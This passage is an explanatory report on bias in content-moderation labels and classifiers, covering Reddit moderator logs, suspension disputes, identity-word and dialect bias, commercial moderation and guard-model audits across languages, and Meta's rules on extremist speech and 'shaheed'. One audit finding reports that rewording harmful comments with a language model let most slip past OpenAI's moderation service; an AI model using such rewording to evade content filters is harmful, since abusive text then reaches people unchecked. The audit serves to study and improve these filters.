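Acceptable examples are a problem too, because they usually come from posts that stayed up, and moderators never reviewed most of those. Samory could separate them from comments that a moderator had explicitly approved, because some subreddits publish their moderators' logs. The full collection covers more than two years and over 4 million actions in more than 400 subreddits. The study uses the 49 English-language subreddits with at least 100 approvals and 100 removals.

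Approved comments were fairly rough. They included swearing, sarcasm, arguments about race and gender, and attacks on the moderators. On measures such as anger, swearing and toxicity, they fell between removed and never-reviewed comments, generally closer to the removed ones. They also had the highest vote scores of the three groups, so other users seem to have valued them. But when Samory compared the comments' overall meaning, he found no consistent pattern across subreddits.

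The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which is not very accurate on Reddit. Kumar and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 16,000 Reddit comments and found that raters considered only about half of the comments that its general toxicity classifier scored at 0.9 or above to be toxic. This weakens the toxicity comparison but doesn't affect Samory's main experiment, which trained new classifiers on the comments' words.

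For each subreddit, Samory took equal numbers of removed, approved and never-reviewed comments. Samory trained one classifier to tell removed comments from never-reviewed ones, which is how researchers usually train such tools, and another to tell removed comments from approved ones. Samory tested both classifiers on both tasks, using comments held back from training, and repeated the procedure ten times.

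| Acceptable examples used in training | Median accuracy, removed against never-reviewed | Median accuracy, removed against approved |
|---|---|---|
| Never-reviewed comments | 74% | 58% |
| Approved comments | 60% | 66% |

The usual method produces a classifier that performs poorly on the comments moderators had to decide about, even though it looks good on others. The classifier trained on never-reviewed comments recognised only 46% of the approved comments as acceptable, slightly worse than chance. If a subreddit had let it act alone, it would have removed the other 54%.

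A likely explanation is that the classifier had learned which comments come to a moderator's attention rather than which ones the moderator removes. It tended to reject approved comments that contained swearing, sexual references or the word "you", which also misled Haiku in Yue's study of news comments. In the invented example of the woman who called out a stranger for using the word "parasites", a classifier like this would probably make the same decision as the first reviewer.

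Outsiders can rarely find out which comments moderators approved, so Samory tried several substitutes. Using unreviewed comments with the lowest vote scores raised the share of approved comments that the classifier recognised from 46% to 54%, and using those most similar to removed comments raised it to 53%. The most toxic unreviewed comments were the worst substitute, probably because moderators would have removed many of them if they had reviewed them.

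The 49 subreddits had all volunteered to publish their logs, so their moderators may be unusually tolerant, particularly of criticism. The classifiers were very simple and used only word frequencies. A modern language model given the whole thread would probably do better, but it wouldn't fix mislabelled examples, and an engineer who tests it only against comments that were never reviewed could still overestimate how well it does.

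### Equal reviewers, unequal labels

Selection bias can also make a platform's labels worse for one group than another, even when reviewers treat both groups the same. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts, and 200 posts in each group break the rules. Users report half of the violating posts in each group. They also report 1% of group A's acceptable posts and 4% of group B's, perhaps because B has organised opponents or writes about more divisive subjects. Reviewers remove every reported post that breaks the rules and wrongly remove 10% of the reported posts that don't.

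| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 200 | 200 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Violating posts that users report | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts that users report | 98 | 392 |
| Acceptable posts that reviewers remove | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| All removals | 109.8 | 139.2 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 8.9% | 28.2% |

The last row comes from dividing the wrongful removals by all removals:

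share of removals that are wrong = (A × r × e) ÷ (A × r × e + V)

where A is the number of acceptable posts, r is the rate at which users report them, e is the rate at which reviewers wrongly remove the ones they see, and V is the number of violating posts that reviewers remove. Only r differs between the groups. Reviewers are equally accurate on both, but about 9% of the "violating" labels on group A's posts are false, against 28% for group B. Someone in group B who writes an acceptable post is four times as likely to lose it.

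Auditors who rechecked each group's queued posts would find nothing wrong with the reviewers, because the error rate on acceptable posts would be 10% for every group. To find the problem, they would have to look at how posts got into the queue or compare the accuracy of removals across groups.

In both groups, 2% of posts break the rules, but a model's training data can make either group look worse, depending on which acceptable examples the engineer uses. If the engineer compares removed posts with everything that stayed up, group B looks worse, with 139 removals per 10,000 posts to group A's 110. If the training data contains only posts that reviewers saw, group A looks worse, because reviewers removed 55% of A's reported posts and only 28% of B's, many of which had been reported baselessly. Samory's approved comments are therefore valuable as difficult examples, but adding them doesn't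 by itself correct for unequal reporting and could reverse the direction of the bias. Whether a model learns either pattern also depends on whether it can distinguish the groups by their writing, for instance by dialect or subject.

Unequal removal rates alone are a poor guide to whether labels are biased. If a group C were like group A except that 400 of its 10,000 posts broke the rules, reviewers would remove about 210 of its posts, nearly twice as many as for A, but fewer than 5% of those removals would be wrong. Of the three groups, C would have the most removals and the most accurate labels, while B would have fewer removals and the least accurate labels.

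### The dispute over conservative accounts

This distinction is central to an argument about American politics. Conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more than they punish liberals. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues found a large difference in punishment but argued that this alone was not evidence of bias.

MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), a statement from the business school where some of the researchers work, describes the study's design. The team identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the US election in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, making the Trump group's suspension rate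 4.4 times as high.

The researchers also measured what the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, divided equally among mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. By these ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. If Twitter suspended people for spreading misinformation, a politically neutral policy would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group, much as neutral reviewers remove more of group C's posts.

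The study also collected ratings from ordinary people, to address the objection that fact-checkers may lean left and that "misinformation" can be a cover for disliking someone's opinions. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that this politically balanced panel contained 970 Republicans and Democrats. The panel rated both the conservative *New York Post* and the *New York Times* as relatively trustworthy. The Trump group still shared far more links to low-quality sites, even when the researchers counted only the Republicans' ratings. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column by Flam, the *New York Post* accused the researchers of concocting "fake science" to justify censorship.

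The ratings by Republicans are good evidence against the charge that the raters were biased, but the study has other weaknesses. The researchers rated websites rather than individual claims, so an accurate article from a poorly rated site still counted against the person who shared it. The study also didn't establish why Twitter suspended each account, as Reason points out. Some suspensions may have had nothing to do with news links. The researchers accept that platforms may have been biased, and claim only that the unequal suspensions don't prove it. They also caution that people who post political hashtags are not typical of Americans, and that the pattern could differ at other times.

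Conservatism was also correlated with sharing lower-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, notes that a survey in 16 countries found that conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did.

Two of the same researchers later tried to avoid using chosen raters and website scores. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where users write notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. An algorithm accepts a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it well.

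The study covered 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Raters found 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, against 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans' posts had 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Democrats had written the larger share of a random sample of posts, so the difference was not due to Republicans posting more.

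The most informative finding is that proposed notes on Republicans' posts won broad support, and so were rated helpful, more often than those on Democrats' posts. If Democrats had simply been attacking Republicans' posts, one would expect their notes to win less support from Republicans. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole difference between the parties to partisan note-writers.

But the algorithm can assess only the notes that someone writes, so a misleading post that nobody challenges isn't counted, just as an abusive post that nobody reports never gets a label. *Request a Note* (2025) cites earlier findings that users prefer to challenge their political opponents, and warns that the imbalance may partly reflect what people choose to check. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) likewise leaves open whether such imbalances come from biased selection or from real differences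 in misinformation. Renault and colleagues are more confident that the difference is real, and they have good evidence for it, but its exact size is less certain.

Other researchers have mostly reached similar conclusions about suspensions and removals. Tech Policy Press' research review *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?* found little empirical evidence that platforms disproportionately deny conservatives access to their services. When the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into alleged censorship, Tech Policy Press collected replies in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. One reply argued that conservatives face more moderation largely because they behave differently online.

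Mosleh's study and the one on Community Notes are about misinformation, so they don't show whether labels for hate speech or harassment are biased against conservatives or any other group. A platform could test this by drawing random posts from each group, including posts nobody reported, and asking careful reviewers to judge them without knowing who wrote them. Comparing the new verdicts with the old ones would show how often each group's acceptable posts were removed and how often its violations stayed up. Outsiders would struggle to run the same test because Meta and X have both made it harder for researchers to get their data.

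## How dialect, identity words and annotators skew abuse labels

Researchers outside the platforms have instead mostly studied public datasets that paid raters labeled for abuse, and classifiers trained on such labels. They describe three ways a classifier can become biased. A word such as "gay" may appear mostly in abusive comments, so the classifier treats the word itself as a sign of abuse. Raters may misread a dialect they don't speak. Raters with different views about racism or free speech may also label the same post differently.

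The evidence is strongest for identity words, because researchers have reduced the bias by changing the training data. Classifiers also flag African American English more often than other English, but the cause is less certain.

### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

A classifier learns to give scores that match the labels in its training data. If most comments containing "gay" are insults, it can match more labels by raising the abuse score whenever the word appears. Harmless comments that use the word would correct this, but the data contains few. The classifier then gives a high score to "I am a gay man".

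Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, where they worked. It had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Together these figures give a rough estimate of how often a comment containing the word was toxic:

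3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5% ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" but only 11% for "black", which is close to the average for all comments.

Better raters would not have solved this, because the training data lacked harmless uses of the identity word. Even if every label had been correct, the classifier could have learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

To test the explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity words that were most over-represented in toxic comments. They trained other models with the same number of random passages, in case any extra text would help. They tested all the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all" or "I am" followed by an identity word. Their measure of how much false-positive rates varied between identity words fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the balanced data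 and rose to 77.7 with the random passages. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

The imbalance was therefore a cause of the bias, though correcting it removed less than a third of the variation.

A simpler test changes one word in a sentence and compares the scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic but not "Some people are straight".

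### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people. A rater who doesn't know AAE may mistake a friendly phrase for an insult and label it offensive. A classifier trained on many such labels learns to associate AAE words with offence, and flags other people who use them. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAE are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers often hire raters.

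Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this pattern in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with software based on words associated with African American English (AAE) or "White-aligned" English. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the larger one. Its correlation with the label "hate speech" was much weaker, and slightly negative in the smaller collection.

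They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly labeled 26.0% of the harmless AAE tweets abusive, against 4.5% of the White-aligned ones. Both classifiers missed harmful tweets more often when the tweets were White-aligned. For example, the one trained on the larger collection classified as harmless 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that raters had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of the AAE tweets marked that way.

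Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same direction of bias with five Twitter datasets, so the disparity is not limited to one set of raters. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, attribute the high false-positive rate for African American English (AAE) partly to models' tendency to amplify bias in their training data.

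Sap and colleagues also tested how information about dialect and race affects raters. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Raters saw the tweet alone, the tweet with its estimated dialect, or the tweet with instructions to consider the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the tweet said 42.5% of the time that an AAE tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among raters shown the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race.

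The tweets were the same in every condition, so the difference in ratings came from how people read them. But the experiment doesn't show which ratings were right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have become more lenient because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. The experiment also didn't compare people who speak African American English (AAE) with people who don't.

### Raters who see different things

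In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who finds a post toxic and why. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearing. In another study, 173 people each rated some of 571 posts, and each post received six ratings.

Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. One questionnaire measured what the researchers call racist beliefs: denying that racial inequality exists, or resenting racial minorities. People who scored higher on it rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Believing that offensive speech should be unrestricted also correlated with lower racism ratings (−0.47), while believing that hate speech does harm correlated with higher ones (+0.53).

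The link was much weaker for the AAE posts, which people with higher scores for racist beliefs rated as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts and less than 1% for AAE posts. In the study with more posts, however, conservatives rated AAE as more offensive and more racist, particularly when a post contained a racial slur that Black speakers often use in a friendly way.

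The researchers expected white raters to find AAE more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. This counts against the idea that AAE gets bad labels simply because most raters are white. It doesn't rule out that people misread an unfamiliar dialect, since not all Black raters speak AAE and some white raters may know it well.

Most datasets hide such disagreements by keeping only the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of one kind of rater would call a post toxic, and 30% of another kind would. If three raters of the first kind judge it, the chance that at least two call it toxic is

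0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

With three annotators of the other kind, the probability of that label is about 22%. A 40-point difference in opinion becomes a 57-point difference in this probability, and the model is trained only on the final label, "toxic" or "not toxic".

Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resemble. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot. The result justifies further study but is not good evidence that Perspective learned from prejudiced raters.

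### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use in a friendly or neutral way. The HateCheck test suite has pairs of sentences that use the same slur differently, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four systems tested by HateCheck's creators in 2021 correctly accepted only about 18–40% of the reclaimed slurs, with two commercial services doing worst. Yet all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many examples of swearing for emphasis and few of slurs used in solidarity. A small language model released for moderation in 2025 still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

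Some friendly speech sounds hostile even without a slur. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) discuss "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people exchange insults in a way that helps them cope with hostility from others. They used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

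This comparison probably combines two errors. Drag queens' friendly insults raise their scores, while white nationalists can keep theirs low by avoiding crude words. An account's score also doesn't show how many of its tweets the classifier misjudged. Although the comparison illustrates well what a toxicity score leaves out, it is a poor estimate of how often LGBTQ people's posts would be wrongly removed.

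### Audits of commercial services

Many websites use outside moderation services, either paid or free. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's Jigsaw unit. They sent about five million queries based on four datasets, altered words to see how the verdicts changed, and estimated how much each word contributed to a verdict.

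The services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, as well as reclaimed slurs and counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse. The woman in the earlier invented case, who repeated "parasites" to reject it, was writing counterspeech.

All five also missed implicit hate, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or openly hateful words. One test sentence, for example, claimed that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but contains no slur and names no race. A classifier that relies on identity words and slurs can therefore flag a group's own conversations while missing the abuse its members receive.

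Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four services and found the largest disparities for sexual orientation. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps and Google's had the smallest. One of the audit's main measures, demographic parity, compares the share of comments flagged for each group, whether or not the comments were abusive. If comments that mention gay people are more likely to be insulting, as they were in the Wikipedia data, even an accurate classifier will flag them more often. Another measure partly addresses this by comparing only comments that are similarly favourable or unfavourable towards the group they mention.

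A classifier that flips a coin has perfect demographic parity, and the audit included one for comparison. Google's service came close to perfect parity. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, the company's service had the lowest overall performance score of the five services, 0.59, against 0.83 for OpenAI's. Small gaps between groups are therefore not enough to recommend a service.

Achara and Chhabra also asked a language model to reword comments. OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before the rewording. Most of the comments it no longer flagged were probably still harmful, because the researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and found that 84 remained harmful after rewording.

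Both audits tested English text, and the services' owners may have since replaced the versions tested. The audits remain relevant to language models because developers use such services on training data as well as posts. According to Achara and Chhabra, OpenAI requires a check with its moderation service before customers fine-tune its GPT models.

### Other languages

Classifiers can also miss abuse because they don't recognize the words. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) gave Perspective two versions of a short sentence telling someone to "let it go". The version that began with a common English obscenity scored 0.97 for toxicity, while the one that began with a Hindi equivalent, written in the Latin alphabet, scored 0.10. Perspective also made the opposite error. "You are a Tamilian!", which refers to Tamil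 people from southern India, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

To find such errors systematically, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they listed the words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They replaced the word "person" in 33 template sentences with many of these words and recorded how the scores changed. Then they asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were.

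In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, but people found them, as a group, no more offensive than words that hardly affected the scores. Insults specific to the country, such as "presstitute" for a journalist, affected the scores less than common English insults did, although Indian raters found them offensive. Nigeria was an exception, because people there rated the words that the researchers had expected to be harmless as somewhat offensive. Even researchers looking for cultural bias can therefore misjudge a word.

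German has the opposite problem from Hindi. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nogara and colleagues which found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A website that uses one threshold for every language will therefore remove a larger share of acceptable posts in German than in other languages.

Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier in French and Portuguese. Its typical score for harmless test sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, but it missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and only 25% in Portuguese. It was poor at telling hate from harmless text in both languages, so whether speakers would face more false flags or more missed hate depended largely on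 how high its scores ran in their language.

Their full comparison covered five open systems in eleven languages. It included guard models, which check the inputs or outputs of another language model against a content policy. The harmless sentences, such as counterspeech, were difficult to classify because they resembled hate. The table gives some results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model released in 2025.

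| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in the Latin alphabet | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The model flags few harmless Hindi sentences because it flags little Hindi at all, so false positives alone would make it seem to treat Hindi speakers best. A larger model doesn't solve this. Qwen3Guard's larger version was much better than its smaller one at separating hate from harmless text in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi.

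Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show, by chance, an average gap of about nine percentage points between the best and worst languages. The gap in missed hate between English and Hindi is 68 points, far too large to be due to chance. But two of the three researchers work for a company that sells online safety tools, and the team tested the guard models on a task somewhat different from the one the models were built for.

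For many languages the main obstacle is a lack of good test data. Sabadin and colleagues point to AfriHate, a collection of posts in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers. Models' performance on it varied greatly by language. In a similar project for Southeast Asia, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog.

### Real differences or biased labels?

A gap between two groups doesn't prove that labels are biased, as the dispute over suspended conservative accounts showed. AAE tweets in a dataset might be abusive more often, or the software that identifies the dialect might be wrong. Sap and colleagues assume in a footnote to their 2019 paper that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but they don't test this.

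| Design | Could real differences in abuse explain the result? | Could errors in detecting dialect explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how often a classifier flags each dialect | Yes | Yes |
| Compare authors by the race they report | Yes | No |
| Compare false positives, using the existing labels | Partly | Yes |
| Change one identity word in a sentence | No | No |
| Tell some raters the dialect of the same tweets | No | Partly |
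| Have speakers of the dialect relabel the posts | No | No, if they also confirm the dialect |

Dialect detection is a serious weakness. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, calls it "tricky and contended" and recommends labels from people over automatic guesses. According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), the usual detector learned from 60 million tweets and their locations. Random errors would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is. But the detector works from words, and raters often find some of the words that mark a tweet as AAE, such as "ass", offensive. It might therefore count rude tweets as AAE more often than polite ones, which would make the gap look larger.

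Sap and colleagues reduced the concern about dialect-detection errors by using 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race. Their classifier labeled tweets by African Americans offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white participants. The ratio was more than two when tweets were grouped by software-estimated dialect. A smaller gap by race is expected, since many African Americans don't tweet in African American English. Errors in dialect detection therefore can't explain the whole disparity, but a real difference in how often the two groups post offensive tweets still could.

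The false-positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0% are better evidence because they cover only tweets that raters had judged inoffensive. They show that the classifier made far more mistakes on AAE, measured against the labels in its dataset, but not that those labels were biased. Even with perfect labels, a classifier could learn to use dialect as a shortcut if the AAE tweets in its training data were abusive more often. The smaller collection began with a search for about 1,000 terms from a hate-speech database, which may well have pulled in AAE tweets containing reclaimed slurs and missed ordinary conversation in the dialect.

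Matched sentences avoid the problem of real differences because they differ only in the wording under test. In an example from the 2019 study, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and an AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%. A linguist had documented that AAE speakers understand the phrase as harmless. Such pairs are convincing evidence of an error, but they are few and chosen by researchers, so they don't measure how often the error occurs in real posts.

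Having people who know the dialect relabel the posts would answer the objection most directly. Ghosh and colleagues came close to this for India, but they asked local people about individual words, not whole posts. In a convincing test for African American English, fluent speakers would judge a random sample of tweets in context, without seeing the original labels.

### Why outsiders can't trace the cause

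Dixon and colleagues could explain their classifier's bias because they had the training data and could change it. An outsider who sends sentences to Perspective sees only the scores, and cannot tell from them whether a phrase in African American English (AAE) scored high because the training data had too few harmless examples, because raters misread the dialect, or because of the instructions those raters received.

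Separating these causes requires the training text, each rater's answers and the guidelines. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) report that Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or exactly what they labelled. The partly public annotation scheme also differs from Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the scheme required only one of the two. Raters who followed their instructions could therefore have marked a comment as toxic just for sounding rude, which would disadvantage dialects and communities that use a lot of swearing.

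Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored the passages in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A disparity measured in 2019 or 2021 may therefore have shrunk, grown or disappeared since, and researchers can't tell from a change in the scores whether Jigsaw changed the labels, the text or the model.

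Perspective still looks unusually open compared with its competitors. Jigsaw itself published the "gay man" failure and ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the amount of criticism as a sign that Perspective was worse than services nobody can inspect. Before its closure, they released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can keep measuring disparities in those scores, but to explain them they would need Jigsaw's models and annotation records, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release.

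## How extremist speech is labelled and what is wrongly caught

A moderator can often recognise an insult from the words alone, but judging whether a post supports terrorism also requires knowing who the post is about and what its author thinks of them. Two people can name the same dead militant and share the same photograph, one to celebrate him and the other to report his death.

Most of the detailed evidence about mistakes in labelling extremist speech concerns Meta's moderation of Arabic, and comes from outside reviews and leaked internal documents. Facebook and Instagram removed acceptable Arabic posts as extremist and also missed posts that supported terrorist groups. Because Meta trains its moderation software on moderators' decisions, some of these mistakes probably became training labels. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a chatbot on them.

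### Lists, rules, fingerprints and classifiers

An extremist label usually starts with a list of banned organisations and people. Meta (2023) said its list includes groups the US government has designated as terrorist, their prominent members, hate groups and criminal organisations. The Intercept reviewed a leaked copy, which also had categories for militarised social movements and violent non-state actors. Meta keeps the list secret from users.

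Meta did show Tier 1, the most serious part of the list, to its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions. According to the Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an opinion published in March 2024, Meta added fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022, more of them criminal than terrorist, and used its procedure for removing entities fewer than ten times.

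Whether a post that names someone on the list breaks the rules also depends on the author's attitude. Until December 2023 Meta banned "praise" of Tier 1 groups and people, which included speaking positively about them. It now bans "glorification", such as justifying a group's violence or celebrating it as an achievement. Users may still report on these groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them.

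Meta requires users to make their intent clear, so it also removes "unclear references", such as a photograph of a listed person with no caption. A removal under these rules may mean only that the reviewer couldn't tell what the author thought. If an engineer labels removed posts "extremist", a model trained on them learns to treat missing context as support for terrorism.

Platforms also identify images and videos using hashes, short codes computed from a file that let software recognise copies without anyone viewing them again. Meta uses a hash database from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies share hashes of terrorist material. A matching hash identifies the file but not the reason for posting it, so one wrong entry can affect every copy. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish how often acceptable content ends up in Meta's own matching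 lists.

Platforms use classifiers to find extremist posts that aren't copies of anything on those lists. According to TIME, platforms began using algorithms to detect extremist content in 2017, and about three years later Facebook said software flagged more than 98% of the content the company removed under its extremism rules. For Arabic posts, a classifier makes the initial check for violations of Meta's rules on dangerous organisations.

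### Six posts about one attack

Suppose a banned group called the Column shells a market and kills nine people. The table applies Meta's current rules to six invented posts about the attack.

| Post | Likely correct verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "The Column hit the market. Heroes!" | Remove | The author celebrates the attack |
| "The Column hit the market. It called its fighters heroes." | Keep | A journalist reports the group's words |
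| "The Column hit the market. Heroes? Murderers." | Keep | The author quotes the praise to condemn it |
| A video of the shelling, with "The Column hit the market. My brother died here." | Keep, unless it is too graphic | The caption shows why a victim posted it |
| "The Column hit the market. Why did people call its fighters heroes?" | Keep | A historian asks a neutral question |
| "The Column hit the market. God have mercy on the martyrs." | Depends | "Martyrs" could mean the fighters or the people they killed |

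All six posts contain the same sentence, and four contain the word "heroes", but only one of those four praises the attack. A classifier that relies on the group's name and a few admiring words would flag the posts by the journalist, the critic and the historian along with the supporter's.

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The supporter uses "heroes" to describe the fighters, while the other three mention that someone else called them that. Counterspeech often depends on this distinction, and Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial services showed that classifiers often miss it. The audit was about hate speech, so it doesn't give an error rate for posts about terrorism. For those posts, the right decision can also depend on a secret list.

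The caption on the victim's video makes its meaning clear, but software that checks only the file's hash does not read the caption. Even a careful human reviewer can misjudge the religious phrase unless the rest of the thread shows whom the author is mourning.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" shows how reviewers can follow a rule and still produce wrong labels. The word is usually translated as "martyr", and many other languages have borrowed it. People use it for soldiers, for victims of attacks and natural disasters, and as a personal name. Until 2024 Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, without the usual exceptions for news, neutral discussion or condemnation. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

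The Board described several posts that Meta would have removed under this rule. In one, a government announces the death of a listed person and uses the honorific. In another, a resident complains about the condition of a road named after a listed person, with "shaheed" in its name. In a third, a human rights defender condemns the state's summary execution of a listed person.

A reviewer who removed the complaint about the road would have applied the rule correctly, so an audit that compared verdicts with the rules would find no mistake, even though the post had nothing to do with terrorism. The Board found that the rule also encouraged mistakes in applying the rules, because people and software that got used to removing the word took less account of context. For example, someone might mourn a relative killed in an attack as "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. The rules allowed that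 post, but it was likely to be removed by mistake because it contained both the word and a listed name.

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 and Israel's military response in Gaza, the Board commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word "shaheed". Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a banned group or person. The analysis is good evidence of how people ordinarily use the word, but weaker evidence of how many removals were wrong, because the researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already taken down. Posts praising Hamas would have been more likely to be among those.

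A majority of the Board recommended ending the blanket ban. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post that called a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained a signal of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up. In the minority, some members thought terrorist groups' use of the word to glorify killers was dangerous enough to justify the ban, and others wanted to err on the side of safety because there was little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals.

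Meta had proposed six signals of violence and doubted that the Oversight Board's three would be enough, so its staff labelled a sample of real posts to check. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), initial results indicated that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech too much, and the company agreed to adopt the change in full.

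Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team found a subsequent 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The increase could be explained by Meta removing fewer of these posts, but people also use the word more when more people are dying. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional posts were about listed people or how many supported terrorism.

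### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

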